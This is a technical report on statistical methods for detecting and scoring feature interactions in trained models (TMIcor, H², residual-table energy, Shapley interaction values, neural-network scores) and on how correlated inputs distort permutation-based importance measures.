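Simon and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions*, avoid fitting the main effects altogether. A logistic regression describes how likely each class is, given the features. Their method, TMIcor, looks at how the features are distributed within each class, and treats a pair as interacting if its correlation differs between the two classes. The statistic is

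$$T = \operatorname{arctanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_2), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3} + \frac{1}{n_2-3}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations in the two classes and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases. The function arctanh stretches the scale near $-1$ and 1, so that the random variation is about the same for weak and strong correlations.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 in one class and $-0.6$ in the other, with 50 cases in each. Since $\operatorname{arctanh}(0.6) = 0.693$, $T$ is 1.386. The standard error is $\sqrt{2/47} = 0.206$, so $T$ is 6.7 standard errors from zero. If each feature has the same average in both classes, SigJEff would score this pair as zero.

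For a single pair, an auditor could look up the p-value in a normal table. With many pairs, Simon and Tibshirani use permutation to estimate the false discovery rate:

1. Within each class, subtract the class average from every feature and divide by the class standard deviation.
2. Compute $T$ for every pair.
3. Shuffle the class labels of these standardised cases, recompute $T$ for every pair, and repeat many times.
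4. Choose a cutoff, and divide the average number of pairs beyond it in the shuffled data by the number beyond it in the real data.

The first step protects the test from main effects. It gives every feature the same average and spread in both classes without changing the correlation within either class. Without it, each shuffled class would mix cases from two groups with different averages, which alone creates correlation. For example, if two features are uncorrelated within the classes but both average two standard deviations higher in one of two equally large classes, their correlation in the shuffled classes would be about 0.5. The test would then compare averages and spreads as well as correlations.

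TMIcor's definition of an interaction differs slightly from a departure from additivity. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes, but the first varies twice as much in the second class. $T$ is zero on average, yet the correct formula for the log-odds contains the product of the two features. Simon and Tibshirani prefer not to count this as an interaction, since the change in spread concerns only one feature. That is reasonable in a search for genes that work together, but an auditor who wants to know whether one feature's effect on the log-odds depends on the other would miss a real interaction.

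With yes-or-no features, additive effects can produce false findings, as they do with the Kendall filter. Suppose the lender in the earlier example instead approves 50% of applicants with neither a home nor a steady job, 88% of those with one and 98% of those with both. The effects still add on the log-odds scale, but the correlation between the two features is $-0.11$ among approved applicants and $-0.06$ among rejected ones. With tens of thousands of applicants, TMIcor would probably report this small difference.

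### TMIcor against pairwise logistic regression

Simon and Tibshirani compared TMIcor with the usual approach of fitting a separate logistic regression for each pair. They simulated 250 healthy and 250 sick people with 100 features in ten blocks of ten. Features in the same block had a correlation of 0.3, except that in sick people the first block had a correlation of either 0 or 0.6. This made 45 of the 4,950 pairs real interactions by their definition. TMIcor had a lower false discovery rate in both cases, by a wider margin when the correlation was 0.6. In that case, the true log-odds also contained moderate squared terms, which the regressions omitted, so part of the effect of those terms appeared as interactions.

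In another set of simulations, the features in the first block also had higher averages in sick people. This did not affect TMIcor, but the logistic regressions became less able to detect any interactions as the main effects grew. Both sets of simulations somewhat favour TMIcor, because Simon and Tibshirani generated normally distributed features and defined the true interactions as differences in correlation. They also tried both methods on gene activity in 59 people with Crohn's disease and 42 healthy people. TMIcor found apparent interactions and the regressions did not, though nobody knows which interactions in these data are real.

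*Convex Hierarchical Testing of Interactions* (Bien, Simon and Tibshirani, 2015) adds a preference for heredity to the same statistic. The method reduces a pair's score by up to half if neither feature has a clear main effect. The score for the pair with correlations of 0.6 and $-0.6$ could drop from 6.7 to about 3.4. In the paper's simulations, the preference lowered the false discovery rate when interactions came with main effects, but testing all pairs equally worked best when they didn't.

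TMIcor works only for outcomes with two classes. For a numerical outcome, the auditor has to go back to shuffling residuals or drawing new outcomes from a main-effects model. The table compares the schemes:

| Scheme | What the auditor shuffles or redraws | What stays in the artificial data | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome permutation | The outcomes | The features and their correlations | The outcome is unrelated to both features; approximately "no interaction" in large samples with a suitable statistic |
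| Outcome permutation within levels of $x_1$ | The outcomes of cases with the same $x_1$ | The features and the main effect of $x_1$ | $x_2$ has neither a main effect nor an interaction with $x_1$ |
| Residual permutation | The residuals of a main-effects fit, which the auditor adds back to its predictions | The features and the fitted main effects | No interaction, provided the main-effects fit is right and the residuals are nearly exchangeable |
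| Parametric bootstrap | New outcomes, drawn from the predicted risks | The features and the fitted main effects | No interaction, provided the main-effects model is right |
| TMIcor | The class labels, after standardising within each class | Each case's standardised feature values | The two features have the same correlation in both classes |

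## Scoring the interaction of a pair inside a trained model

The permutation tests described so far check for interactions in a fixed set of cases. An auditor who has the trained model can also set two features to any values and see how the prediction changes. Scores based on these changes measure interactions in the model, which may not exist in the data. The scores can be used to rank pairs, but deciding how high a score must be to count requires a significance test.

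### The residual table and its energy

The most direct score starts from the partial-dependence surface. The auditor chooses a few values of each feature, such as twelve quantiles of age or every category of region, and computes the average prediction for each combination $(a,b)$:

$$F(a,b) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i \text{ with } x_j = a,\ x_k = b).$$

Twelve values per feature give 144 cells per pair, so averaging each cell over 3,000 rows, as Gao and Sun do, takes 432,000 predictions.

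The surface still contains both main effects. To remove them, the auditor subtracts from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the overall mean:

$$\text{residual} = \text{cell} - \text{row mean} - \text{column mean} + \text{overall mean}.$$

In the non-additive table from the start of the report, one cell is 40 above its additive value. The row means are 110, 100 and 100, the column means are 86.7 and 120, and the overall mean is 103.3.

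| | Prediction, $x_2=0$ | Prediction, $x_2=1$ | Residual, $x_2=0$ | Residual, $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 100 | 120 | 6.7 | $-6.7$ |
| $x_1=2$ | 90 | 110 | 6.7 | $-6.7$ |
| $x_1=3$ | 70 | 130 | $-13.3$ | 13.3 |

The changed cell has a residual of only 13.3 because its row and column means absorb the rest of the 40. Lowering the cell to its left by 40 instead would have given the same residuals. The residual table therefore shows the shape of the interaction, but the auditor can't identify the changed cell from it.

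The energy of the table is the weighted mean of its squared cells, with quantiles weighted equally and categories weighted by frequency. Here the energy is 88.9, and its square root, 9.4, is in the units of the prediction. Gao and Sun prove that the energy equals the mean squared gap between the surface and the closest additive table. The energy is zero exactly when the surface is additive, and adding any function of a single feature to the model leaves it unchanged.

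The residual table from a real model can be easy to read. In the French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and one cell held 64% of its energy. New cars of brand B12 had a residual of 0.85 on the log claim rate, so the model predicted $e^{0.85}$, or about 2.3, times the rate expected from the separate effects of age and brand. The raw data show the same pattern, with 0.45 claims per policy-year for new B12 cars, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

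### How H² can rank a negligible pair first

The best-known score for pairs is older. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, proposed the statistic

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})},$$

where $F_{jk}$ is the surface, $F_j$ and $F_k$ are the one-feature partial-dependence curves, and all three have a mean of zero. The sums run over the observed cases instead of a grid. On a grid, the statistic becomes

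$$H^2 = \frac{\Delta}{M + \Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the energy and $M$ is the part of the surface's variance that comes from the two main effects. In the small table $M = 300$, so $H^2 = 88.9/388.9 = 0.23$, which means that 23% of the surface's variation is not additive.

A share between 0 and 1 looks easier to interpret than an energy, but it ignores how much the surface varies in the first place. Gao and Sun show the consequence with the model

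$$f = 10x_1 + x_1x_2 + e\,x_3x_4,$$

whose inputs are independent and equal to $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance. When the auditor averages over $x_3$ and $x_4$, the last term vanishes, and the surface of the first pair is:

| | $x_2=-1$ | $x_2=1$ | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=-1$ | $-9$ | $-11$ | $-10$ |
| $x_1=1$ | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The residuals are all $1$ or $-1$, so $\Delta = 1$. The main effect of $x_1$ gives $M = 100$, so $H^2 = 1/101$. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, the surface is $e\,x_3x_4$, which has no main effects, so $\Delta = e^2$, $M = 0$ and $H^2 = 1$. If $e$ is 0.001, the second pair moves the prediction by only a thousandth of a unit but still gets the highest possible score. Making $e$ smaller doesn't lower the score, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. In general, $H^2$ ranks the pair with less energy first whenever that pair has the lower $M/\Delta$.

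A fitted model contains many such tiny terms. If 40 of its 50 inputs are irrelevant, they form 780 pairs. Each pair has a nearly flat surface, and the shape of that surface is mostly an accident of training. Some of those shapes will be far from additive.

Friedman and Popescu partly anticipated this problem, warning that an interaction can be highly significant but have little influence on the model. For anyone interested only in influential interactions, they suggested using the variance of all the model's predictions as the denominator. In the example this variance is $101 + e^2$, so the two pairs score $1/(101+e^2)$ and $e^2/(101+e^2)$. Every pair now has the same denominator, so the numerator alone determines the ranking. They also noted that an auditor need only consider features with a noticeable overall importance in the model, which would also have ruled out $x_3$ and $x_4$.

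Later users have often applied the original formula to every pair. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a test on a standard simulated benchmark, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact and $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ have no effect. In a gradient-boosted model, the two highest H-statistics belonged to pairs of irrelevant features, $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest on the same benchmark and found strong apparent interactions among the five irrelevant features. These mostly disappeared when they dropped the denominator and took the square root of the average numerator, which is essentially the square root of the energy.

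The value of $H^2$ is also hard to judge on its own. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, says that no critical value separates an interaction from no interaction and recommends looking at the surface too. Scores from different models are not comparable, even when the denominator is the variance of all predictions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* describes a version with this denominator that measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others. In an example in *REPID* (2022), reducing a feature's main effect from 1 to 0.1 raised this score, although the feature's interactions stayed the same.

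Checking the surface also helps with the undivided score. In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found a moderate score for a patient's number of sexual partners and number of past sexually transmitted diseases, but the pair's surface was flat. They computed the scores from only 30 patients, which may partly explain the mismatch.

### Shapley interaction values

When averaged in absolute value, ordinary Shapley values could not tell the product $x_1x_2$ from the sum $(x_1+x_2)/2$. A Shapley interaction value does separate them. As before, let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep the values of the case in question. With two features, the interaction value is the effect of adding $x_1$ when $x_2$ is already present, minus its effect when $x_2$ is absent:

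$$\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] - \big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big].$$

For the product this is $[x_1x_2 - 0] - [0 - 0] = x_1x_2$. For the sum it is $x_1/2 - x_1/2 = 0$.

In the small table of predictions, take the case with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and suppose that all six cells are equally common. The interaction value is $[130 - 120] - [100 - 103.3] = 13.3$, which is exactly the residual of that cell. The two approaches part ways only when the model has more features. The residual table averages over all the other features, whereas the Shapley calculation also looks at what happens when some of them keep their values. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the value for $p$ features as

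$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac12 \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other features. The factor of one half splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect, which for $x_1$ in the product model is $x_1x_2/2 - x_1x_2/2 = 0$. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) arranges the results for one prediction in a matrix, with the main effects on the diagonal and the interactions elsewhere.

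The auditor ranks pairs over a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of each pair's interaction scores. For $x_1x_2$, the signed scores would average to zero, since half are 1 and half are $-1$.

An interaction value doesn't show how two features work together, because different relationships can produce the same value. Oh compares two rules for features that are each "high" in half of all cases. The first rule predicts 1 if either feature is high. In the case to explain, both are high, so either would have been enough, and the interaction value is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. The second rule predicts 1 only if both features are high. In the case to explain, only the first is high, the low second feature keeps it from having an effect, and the value is again $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$.

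In models trained on functions of this kind, the sign and size of the Shapley values for the feature and the pair never distinguished substitution from switching off. When Oh also used the total attribution of all the other features, accuracy across all effect types rose from about 50% to between 88% and 91%. An auditor who needs to explain a decision, not just rank pairs, should therefore look at the terms in the difference as well as the result.

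### Scores that read the model's internals

Applying the Shapley formula directly takes a lot of computation, because with 25 features each pair has $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million, sets $S$. For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues find $v(S)$ by sending the case down the tree. At a split on a feature in $S$, they follow the branch where the case belongs. At any other split, they follow both branches and weight them by the share of training cases that went each way. Their algorithm does this for all sets at once by tracking how many sets of each size reach each leaf. Running it with feature $j$ present and again with $j$ absent gives the interaction values of $j$ with every other feature.

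Neural networks have scores of their own. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), scores a pair from the weights alone:

$$\omega_{ij} = \sum_h z_h \min\big(|w_{hi}|, |w_{hj}|\big).$$

The sum runs over the units $h$ of the first hidden layer, $w_{hi}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $h$, and $z_h$ measures how strongly the unit can influence the output. To get $z_h$, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds the products. A unit with weights of 3 and 0.1 on the two features and an influence of 2 contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Taking the smaller weight makes sense because a unit with zero weight on one of the features can't make them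 interact.

The score is fast but can be wrong, because absolute weights don't show when two units cancel. Let $\mathrm{relu}(u)$ be $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and take the network

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_1-x_2).$$

This equals $x_1+x_2$ for every input, so the features do not interact, yet each unit contributes 1 and the pair scores 2. Tsang and colleagues recognise that a network can represent main effects in ways that look like interactions, so they add a small separate network for each feature, which should take over its main effect.

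This remedy raised the AUC, the chance that a true pair scores above a false one, from 0.85 to 0.996 on one of the ten test functions. On another it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because the separate networks absorbed part of a three-feature interaction that resembles three separate curves. The remedy must also be in place before training, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it.

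Another approach uses derivatives, because a smooth function with no interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ has a second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ of zero everywhere. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) builds on Integrated Gradients, which explains a prediction by adding up first derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained. Its method, Integrated Hessians, does the same with second derivatives. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere even when features interact. The method therefore needs a smooth substitute for ReLU, such as softplus.

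### How well the scores rank known interactions

Gao and Sun compared these scores on twelve functions with known interactions, including the ten from the NID paper. They simulated 10,000 cases from each function and repeated this 32 times. Recall@15 is the share of the true pairs that a score places in its top 15. Average precision takes the whole ranking into account. All scores for one type of model used the same fitted models:

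| Score | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Shapley interaction values (TreeSHAP) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| $H^2$ | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Energy | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The energy performs as well as the best score for each type of model, although it needs only predictions. An auditor without access to a model's internals can therefore score pairs almost as well as one with access, at least on functions like these.

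The energy and $H^2$ differ only in the denominator, so dividing by the surface's variation accounts for the whole drop from 0.88 to 0.48. In 96 of the runs, Gao and Sun checked the false pairs in the top 15 by $H^2$, and 88% of those pairs joined two irrelevant features. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten highest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by $H^2$. The other ten in that top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features, with energies at most 1/10,000 of the weakest true pair's.

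$H^2$ can rank true pairs this poorly while getting few comparisons wrong. Where the energy ranked a true pair above a false one, $H^2$ reversed the order in only 7.5% of comparisons. But if 7.5% of 425 false pairs outrank a true pair, 32 pairs stand ahead of it, which puts it far outside the top 15. The same arithmetic may explain much of NID's poor result. Tsang and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.92 on functions with only ten inputs and 45 pairs. With 425 false pairs, the same AUC would put 34 of them above a typical true pair.

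Gao and Sun use the energy in their own method, so a separate comparison is useful. Oh tested $H^2$ on seven simpler functions with eight inputs and measured precision, the share of the $k$ top-ranked pairs that are true, where $k$ is the number of true pairs. $H^2$ had perfect precision on the true functions and on random forests, but only 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on a neural network. Shapley-type scores, averaged over cases, ranked all the true pairs first for every model. $H^2$ probably did worst on the neural network because the network leaves a slight curvature between almost all its inputs, which $H^2$ magnifies.

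There is also a theoretical reason to trust the energy. The strength of an interaction here is the square root of its energy. If the weakest true interaction has strength 1, and training and sampling errors shift every surface by less than 0.5 on the same scale, then every true pair stays above 0.5 and every other pair stays below it. Gao and Sun prove this for any number of pairs. No similar guarantee exists for $H^2$, since even a tiny error can produce a surface with a score of 1.

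### What an averaged surface misses

The energy and $H^2$ can both miss interactions because they start from a surface that averages over all the other features. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2x_3$, again with independent inputs of $-1$ or $1$. When $x_3 = 1$, the table for $x_1$ and $x_2$ matches that of the product $x_1x_2$, and when $x_3 = -1$, every cell has the opposite sign. Each cell therefore averages to zero, so the pair has zero energy, as do the other two pairs. An auditor who screens pairs by energy would conclude that this model has no interactions.

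The same happens when the sign of an interaction depends on a subgroup. Suppose a model predicts that, for women, taking two drugs together is riskier than their separate effects suggest, and that for men it is safer by the same amount. If there are as many men as women, the residual table for the two drugs is zero.

Exact cancellation requires an even balance, but an uneven one still hides most of the effect. If $x_3$ is 1 in 60% of cases, its average is 0.2. The residuals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ shrink to 0.2 or $-0.2$, and the energy is 0.04 instead of 1. (A change of sign within the pair's own table does no harm, because the energy squares each cell before averaging.)

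Shapley interaction values do better here, because some of the sets $S$ contain the third feature. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-way product, the difference is 0 when $x_3$ is absent and $x_1x_2x_3$ when it is present. Each case has a weight of one half, so the total interaction, $\Phi_{12}+\Phi_{21}$, is $x_1x_2x_3/2$, with an average absolute value of $1/2$. But the model $(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)/2$, which has no three-way term, also gives an average of $1/2$ for each pair, so the auditor learns that the features interact but not whether they do so in pairs or all together.

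Friedman and Popescu address that question with a statistic that measures the share of variation in the three-feature partial dependence that single features and pairs don't explain. It equals 1 for $x_1x_2x_3$ and 0 for the sum of pairs. Its denominator has the same weakness as that of $H^2$, and there are far more triples than pairs to search.

The auditor can instead compute a separate residual table for each row of the data, or for each subgroup of interest, and average the energies rather than the tables. This takes less computation because it requires no further predictions; the auditor has already computed every cell for every row. In the three-way product, each row's table has an energy of 1, so nothing cancels and the average is also 1.

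Individual comparisons are noisier than averages. Tree models predict in steps, which can make features appear to interact in a single comparison even if they don't on average. When Oh labelled how features act in fitted models, labels based on a majority vote over individual comparisons matched those for the true function only 42% to 52% of the time. Averaging the effects before labelling, resampling the averages and ignoring very small effects raised the agreement to 95%. An auditor who suspects that a pair interacts differently in a particular subgroup will usually do better to average within that subgroup, because this keeps most of the noise reduction and still shows an interaction that has the opposite sign elsewhere.

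## What correlated inputs do to pair scores

To score a pair, an auditor sets features to chosen values and leaves the rest of each row unchanged. When inputs are correlated, some of the resulting rows describe cases that don't exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant. The training data contains no pregnant men, but the model still returns predictions for them, so the score partly measures how the model extrapolates.

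Correlation causes a different problem during training. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can express one effect through either of them or through their product. The trained model may then contain a spurious interaction or lack a real one, with little loss of predictive accuracy.

### Inputs the model never saw

Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. Among 2,000 cases, usually none will have $x_1$ in its lowest quarter and $x_2$ in its highest. Shuffling $x_1$ creates about 125 such cases. On a grid of twelve quantiles per feature, this corner and the opposite one make up 18 of the 144 cells, and the energy gives them as much weight as cells full of real cases. $H^2$ evaluates the surface only at observed pairs of values, but its one-feature curves still combine each value of $x_1$ with every observed value of $x_2$.

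Sometimes the new rows contain values that cannot occur together. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a model with an input computed from the size, width and length of an image. If an auditor shuffles the width alone, the computed input no longer matches it. Changing the raw measurement and recomputing the inputs that depend on it would avoid this particular error.

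Hooker and Mentch measured the effect of extrapolation on single-feature scores, using a simulation with a known answer:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 observations of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and ranked the features by permutation importance. The first two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9, and the others were independent. The forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regressions ranked the features in the right order, as did all three methods when all ten features were independent.

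In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, larger samples removed the error when correlations were weak, but the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 observations when correlations were strong.

The linear regression is safe here because it has the same slope everywhere. Shuffling a feature with coefficient $\beta$ raises its mean squared error by $2\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. A forest has no constant slope to extrapolate, since each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. An input with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$ has no training cases nearby, so its leaf extends to more distant ones, where both features are low in one direction and both are high in the other.

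Hooker and Mentch show this with an outcome that depends only on $x_1$. The forest's predictions were about right among the real cases, but outside them they also depended on $x_2$, so shuffling this irrelevant feature increased the error. When neural networks were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions differed more from one another as the inputs moved away from the real cases.

A simplified table shows what this can do to a pair score. The true outcome is $x_1$, no real cases fall in the two corners in bold, and the forest predicts 1 there because half of its trees follow $x_1$ and the other half follow $x_2$:

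| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | **1** | 2 | 2 |

This table has an energy of 0.07 and an $H^2$ of 0.17, although $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome. If the corners held the correct values, 0 and 2, both scores would be zero. The forest does contain this interaction, but only where there are no data.

Correlation can distort a pair score even if the model extrapolates perfectly. Wright and colleagues had most success with a score that compares the joint importance of a pair with the sum of its two single importances. In the linear model that Hooker and Mentch simulated, shuffling $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone adds 0.17 to the mean squared error, so the single importances sum to 0.33. Shuffling them together as a block adds twice the variance of $x_1 + x_2$, which is 0.33 without correlation and 0.63 with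 it. With correlation, the joint importance therefore exceeds the sum by 0.30, which looks like an interaction even though the model has none.

### Which models extrapolate badly

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a different result for neural networks. Only the forest overrated the correlated features. The network's error on new data was about 0.01, the same as the noise variance, so it had probably learned something very close to the true linear function and extrapolated it correctly. Hooker and Mentch's networks presumably fitted less well.

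The result was reversed on the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 neighbourhoods, where shuffling a feature harmed a linear regression much more than a random forest. Borgonovo and colleagues trained the regression with products of features included, and it explained about 92% of the variance in new data. Shuffling ZN, a measure of how much land is zoned for large plots, raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the regression then did far worse than predicting the average for every neighbourhood. A forest averages observed outcomes and can't predict a value outside their range, but a product of two features can become very large when shuffling combines values that don't normally occur together.

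Shapley values have the same weakness, because they also average predictions over mixed rows. For one neighbourhood with a value of 8,800 dollars and a prediction of 6,000, the regression's Shapley value for the tax rate was 448,000 dollars. One of the predictions used to compute it was about minus one million dollars. Shapley interaction values use the same function $v(S)$, so they are likely to have similar problems.

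A quick check is to compare the predictions with the range of real outcomes before computing any score. If the predictions fall far outside that range, as they do here, the score is mostly extrapolation. This check would not have flagged the forest in the table above, because its false corner values look ordinary.

### One effect, several formulas

Take again the curved outcome $x_1^2$ from the discussion of the parametric bootstrap, where $x_2$ has no effect but is correlated with $x_1$. For standard normal features with correlation $r$, the covariance of $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ is $3r - r = 2r$. Their variances are 2 and $1 + r^2$, so

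$$\mathrm{corr}(x_1^2,\ x_1x_2) = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}} = \frac{\sqrt2\, r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

For two jointly normal inputs with mean zero and correlation $r$, the correlation between their product and the square of one input is 0.63 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $r = 0.9$. If the outcome is that square, a model that uses the product instead can explain 90% of the outcome's variance at $r = 0.9$, and an audit of that model will find a strong interaction.

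The reverse is even easier, because two curves can replace a product almost perfectly:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 - \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms are main effects. The last is small when the features nearly agree. The best additive approximation explains a share $4r^2/(1+r^2)^2$ of the product's variance, and what it leaves over is all that a regression has for estimating the interaction:

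| Correlation $r$ | Correlation of $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ | Share of the product that additive curves explain | Cases needed to detect the same interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1× |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 64% | 2.2× |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 95% | 13× |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 99% | 50× |

(The last column assumes the same coefficient and noise, and a regression that includes both squares.)

At $r = 0.9$, an additive model can explain 99% of the variance in an outcome equal to $x_1x_2$, and an audit of that model will find no interaction. Held-out accuracy therefore barely helps the auditor choose between the additive model and one that computes the product. The two differ clearly only in the empty corners of the input space. For the input $(2, -2)$, the product is $-4$ and the additive approximation is about 4.

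Friedman and Popescu warned in the paper that introduced $H^2$ that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true function, because interactions between a feature and others correlated with it can approximate a curved effect of that feature alone. In a tree, two features can interact only if both appear on the same path from the root to a leaf. To limit spurious interactions as a tree grows, Friedman and Popescu therefore multiply the improvement from a candidate split by a factor $\kappa$ greater than 1 if its feature already appears higher up on the path.

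For example, suppose a tree has split on income. A second split on income would reduce the error by 9.5, and a split on the credit limit, which is closely correlated with income, would reduce it by 10. An ordinary tree would split on the credit limit. With $\kappa = 1.1$, the reduction from income is multiplied by 1.1 to give 10.45, so the tree splits on income again and the path still involves only one feature. A feature that does interact with income and would reduce the error by 15 would still be chosen. The credit limit can also be used in other trees, where its effect is added to that of income.

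Too high a $\kappa$ would exclude real interactions, so Friedman and Popescu recommend the highest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data. They also note that the rule works only for trees, and less well for kinds of association other than collinearity. Above all, someone has to apply it during training, so an auditor of a finished model gets whichever version the training method happened to choose. With near-duplicate features, that choice can strongly favor one of them. When Oh included a near-copy of another feature, his method labelled the copy inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions.

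### Shuffling within the data, or refitting

The usual repair for extrapolation is conditional permutation, in which the auditor shuffles $x_1$ only among cases with similar values of the other features, for example within narrow bins of $x_2$. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), conditional sampling has a theoretical advantage over ordinary permutation importance because it does not need the extra assumption that shuffled inputs stay within the combinations the data can contain.

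Ordinary shuffling measures how much the model relies on $x_1$, but conditional shuffling measures how much it relies on whatever $x_1$ adds to the other features. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct importance of $x_1$ falls from 0.1667 without correlation to 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. That puts it below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. An auditor who screened single features by this score would drop both $x_1$ and $x_2$, although shuffling the two together reduces accuracy more than shuffling any other feature.

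Another repair is to remove a feature, retrain the model and record the loss of accuracy. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says this estimates the same quantity as conditional permutation. In practice, Hooker and Mentch found that conditional simulation and three methods that retrain the model gave about the same ranking, and all four ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when the two were correlated. For linear models, dividing each feature's score by the share of the feature that the others don't predict restores the original order. For more flexible models, Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle correlated features together and then retrain. With 50 features, doing this for every pair means training 1,225 more models.

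Retraining also means that the audit no longer examines the model in use. In hourly data on bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it in a trained forest, but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. The original forest may well have depended on temperature, while a retrained one could get nearly the same information from other features. The first ranking is useful for running the current forest, and the second for deciding whether to keep collecting temperature data.

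Refitting also hid relevant features in a simulation by Liu and Zheng with 200 cases and 500 correlated features. The scores barely separated half of the relevant features from noise, partly, they suggest, because correlated features could replace one another. Their method, LAMPS, leaves each feature out of at least a fifth of its small models, so no substitute is available in every model. In a test with one relevant feature and one correlated noise feature, LAMPS favoured the relevant feature at every correlation, but rejected the noise feature only when the correlation was 0.7 or less.

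### Restricted permutations

With many features, conditional permutation runs into a practical limit. Few cases agree on all the other features, so the bins have to be wide, and shuffling within wide bins brings back the extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a method that needs no bins:

1. Replace each value by a normal score according to its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the extremes become large negative or positive numbers.
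2. Predict the score of the chosen feature from the scores of all the others, and keep the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.

Shuffling residuals on the original scale can still produce values outside the feature's range, and converting by rank prevents this. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal.

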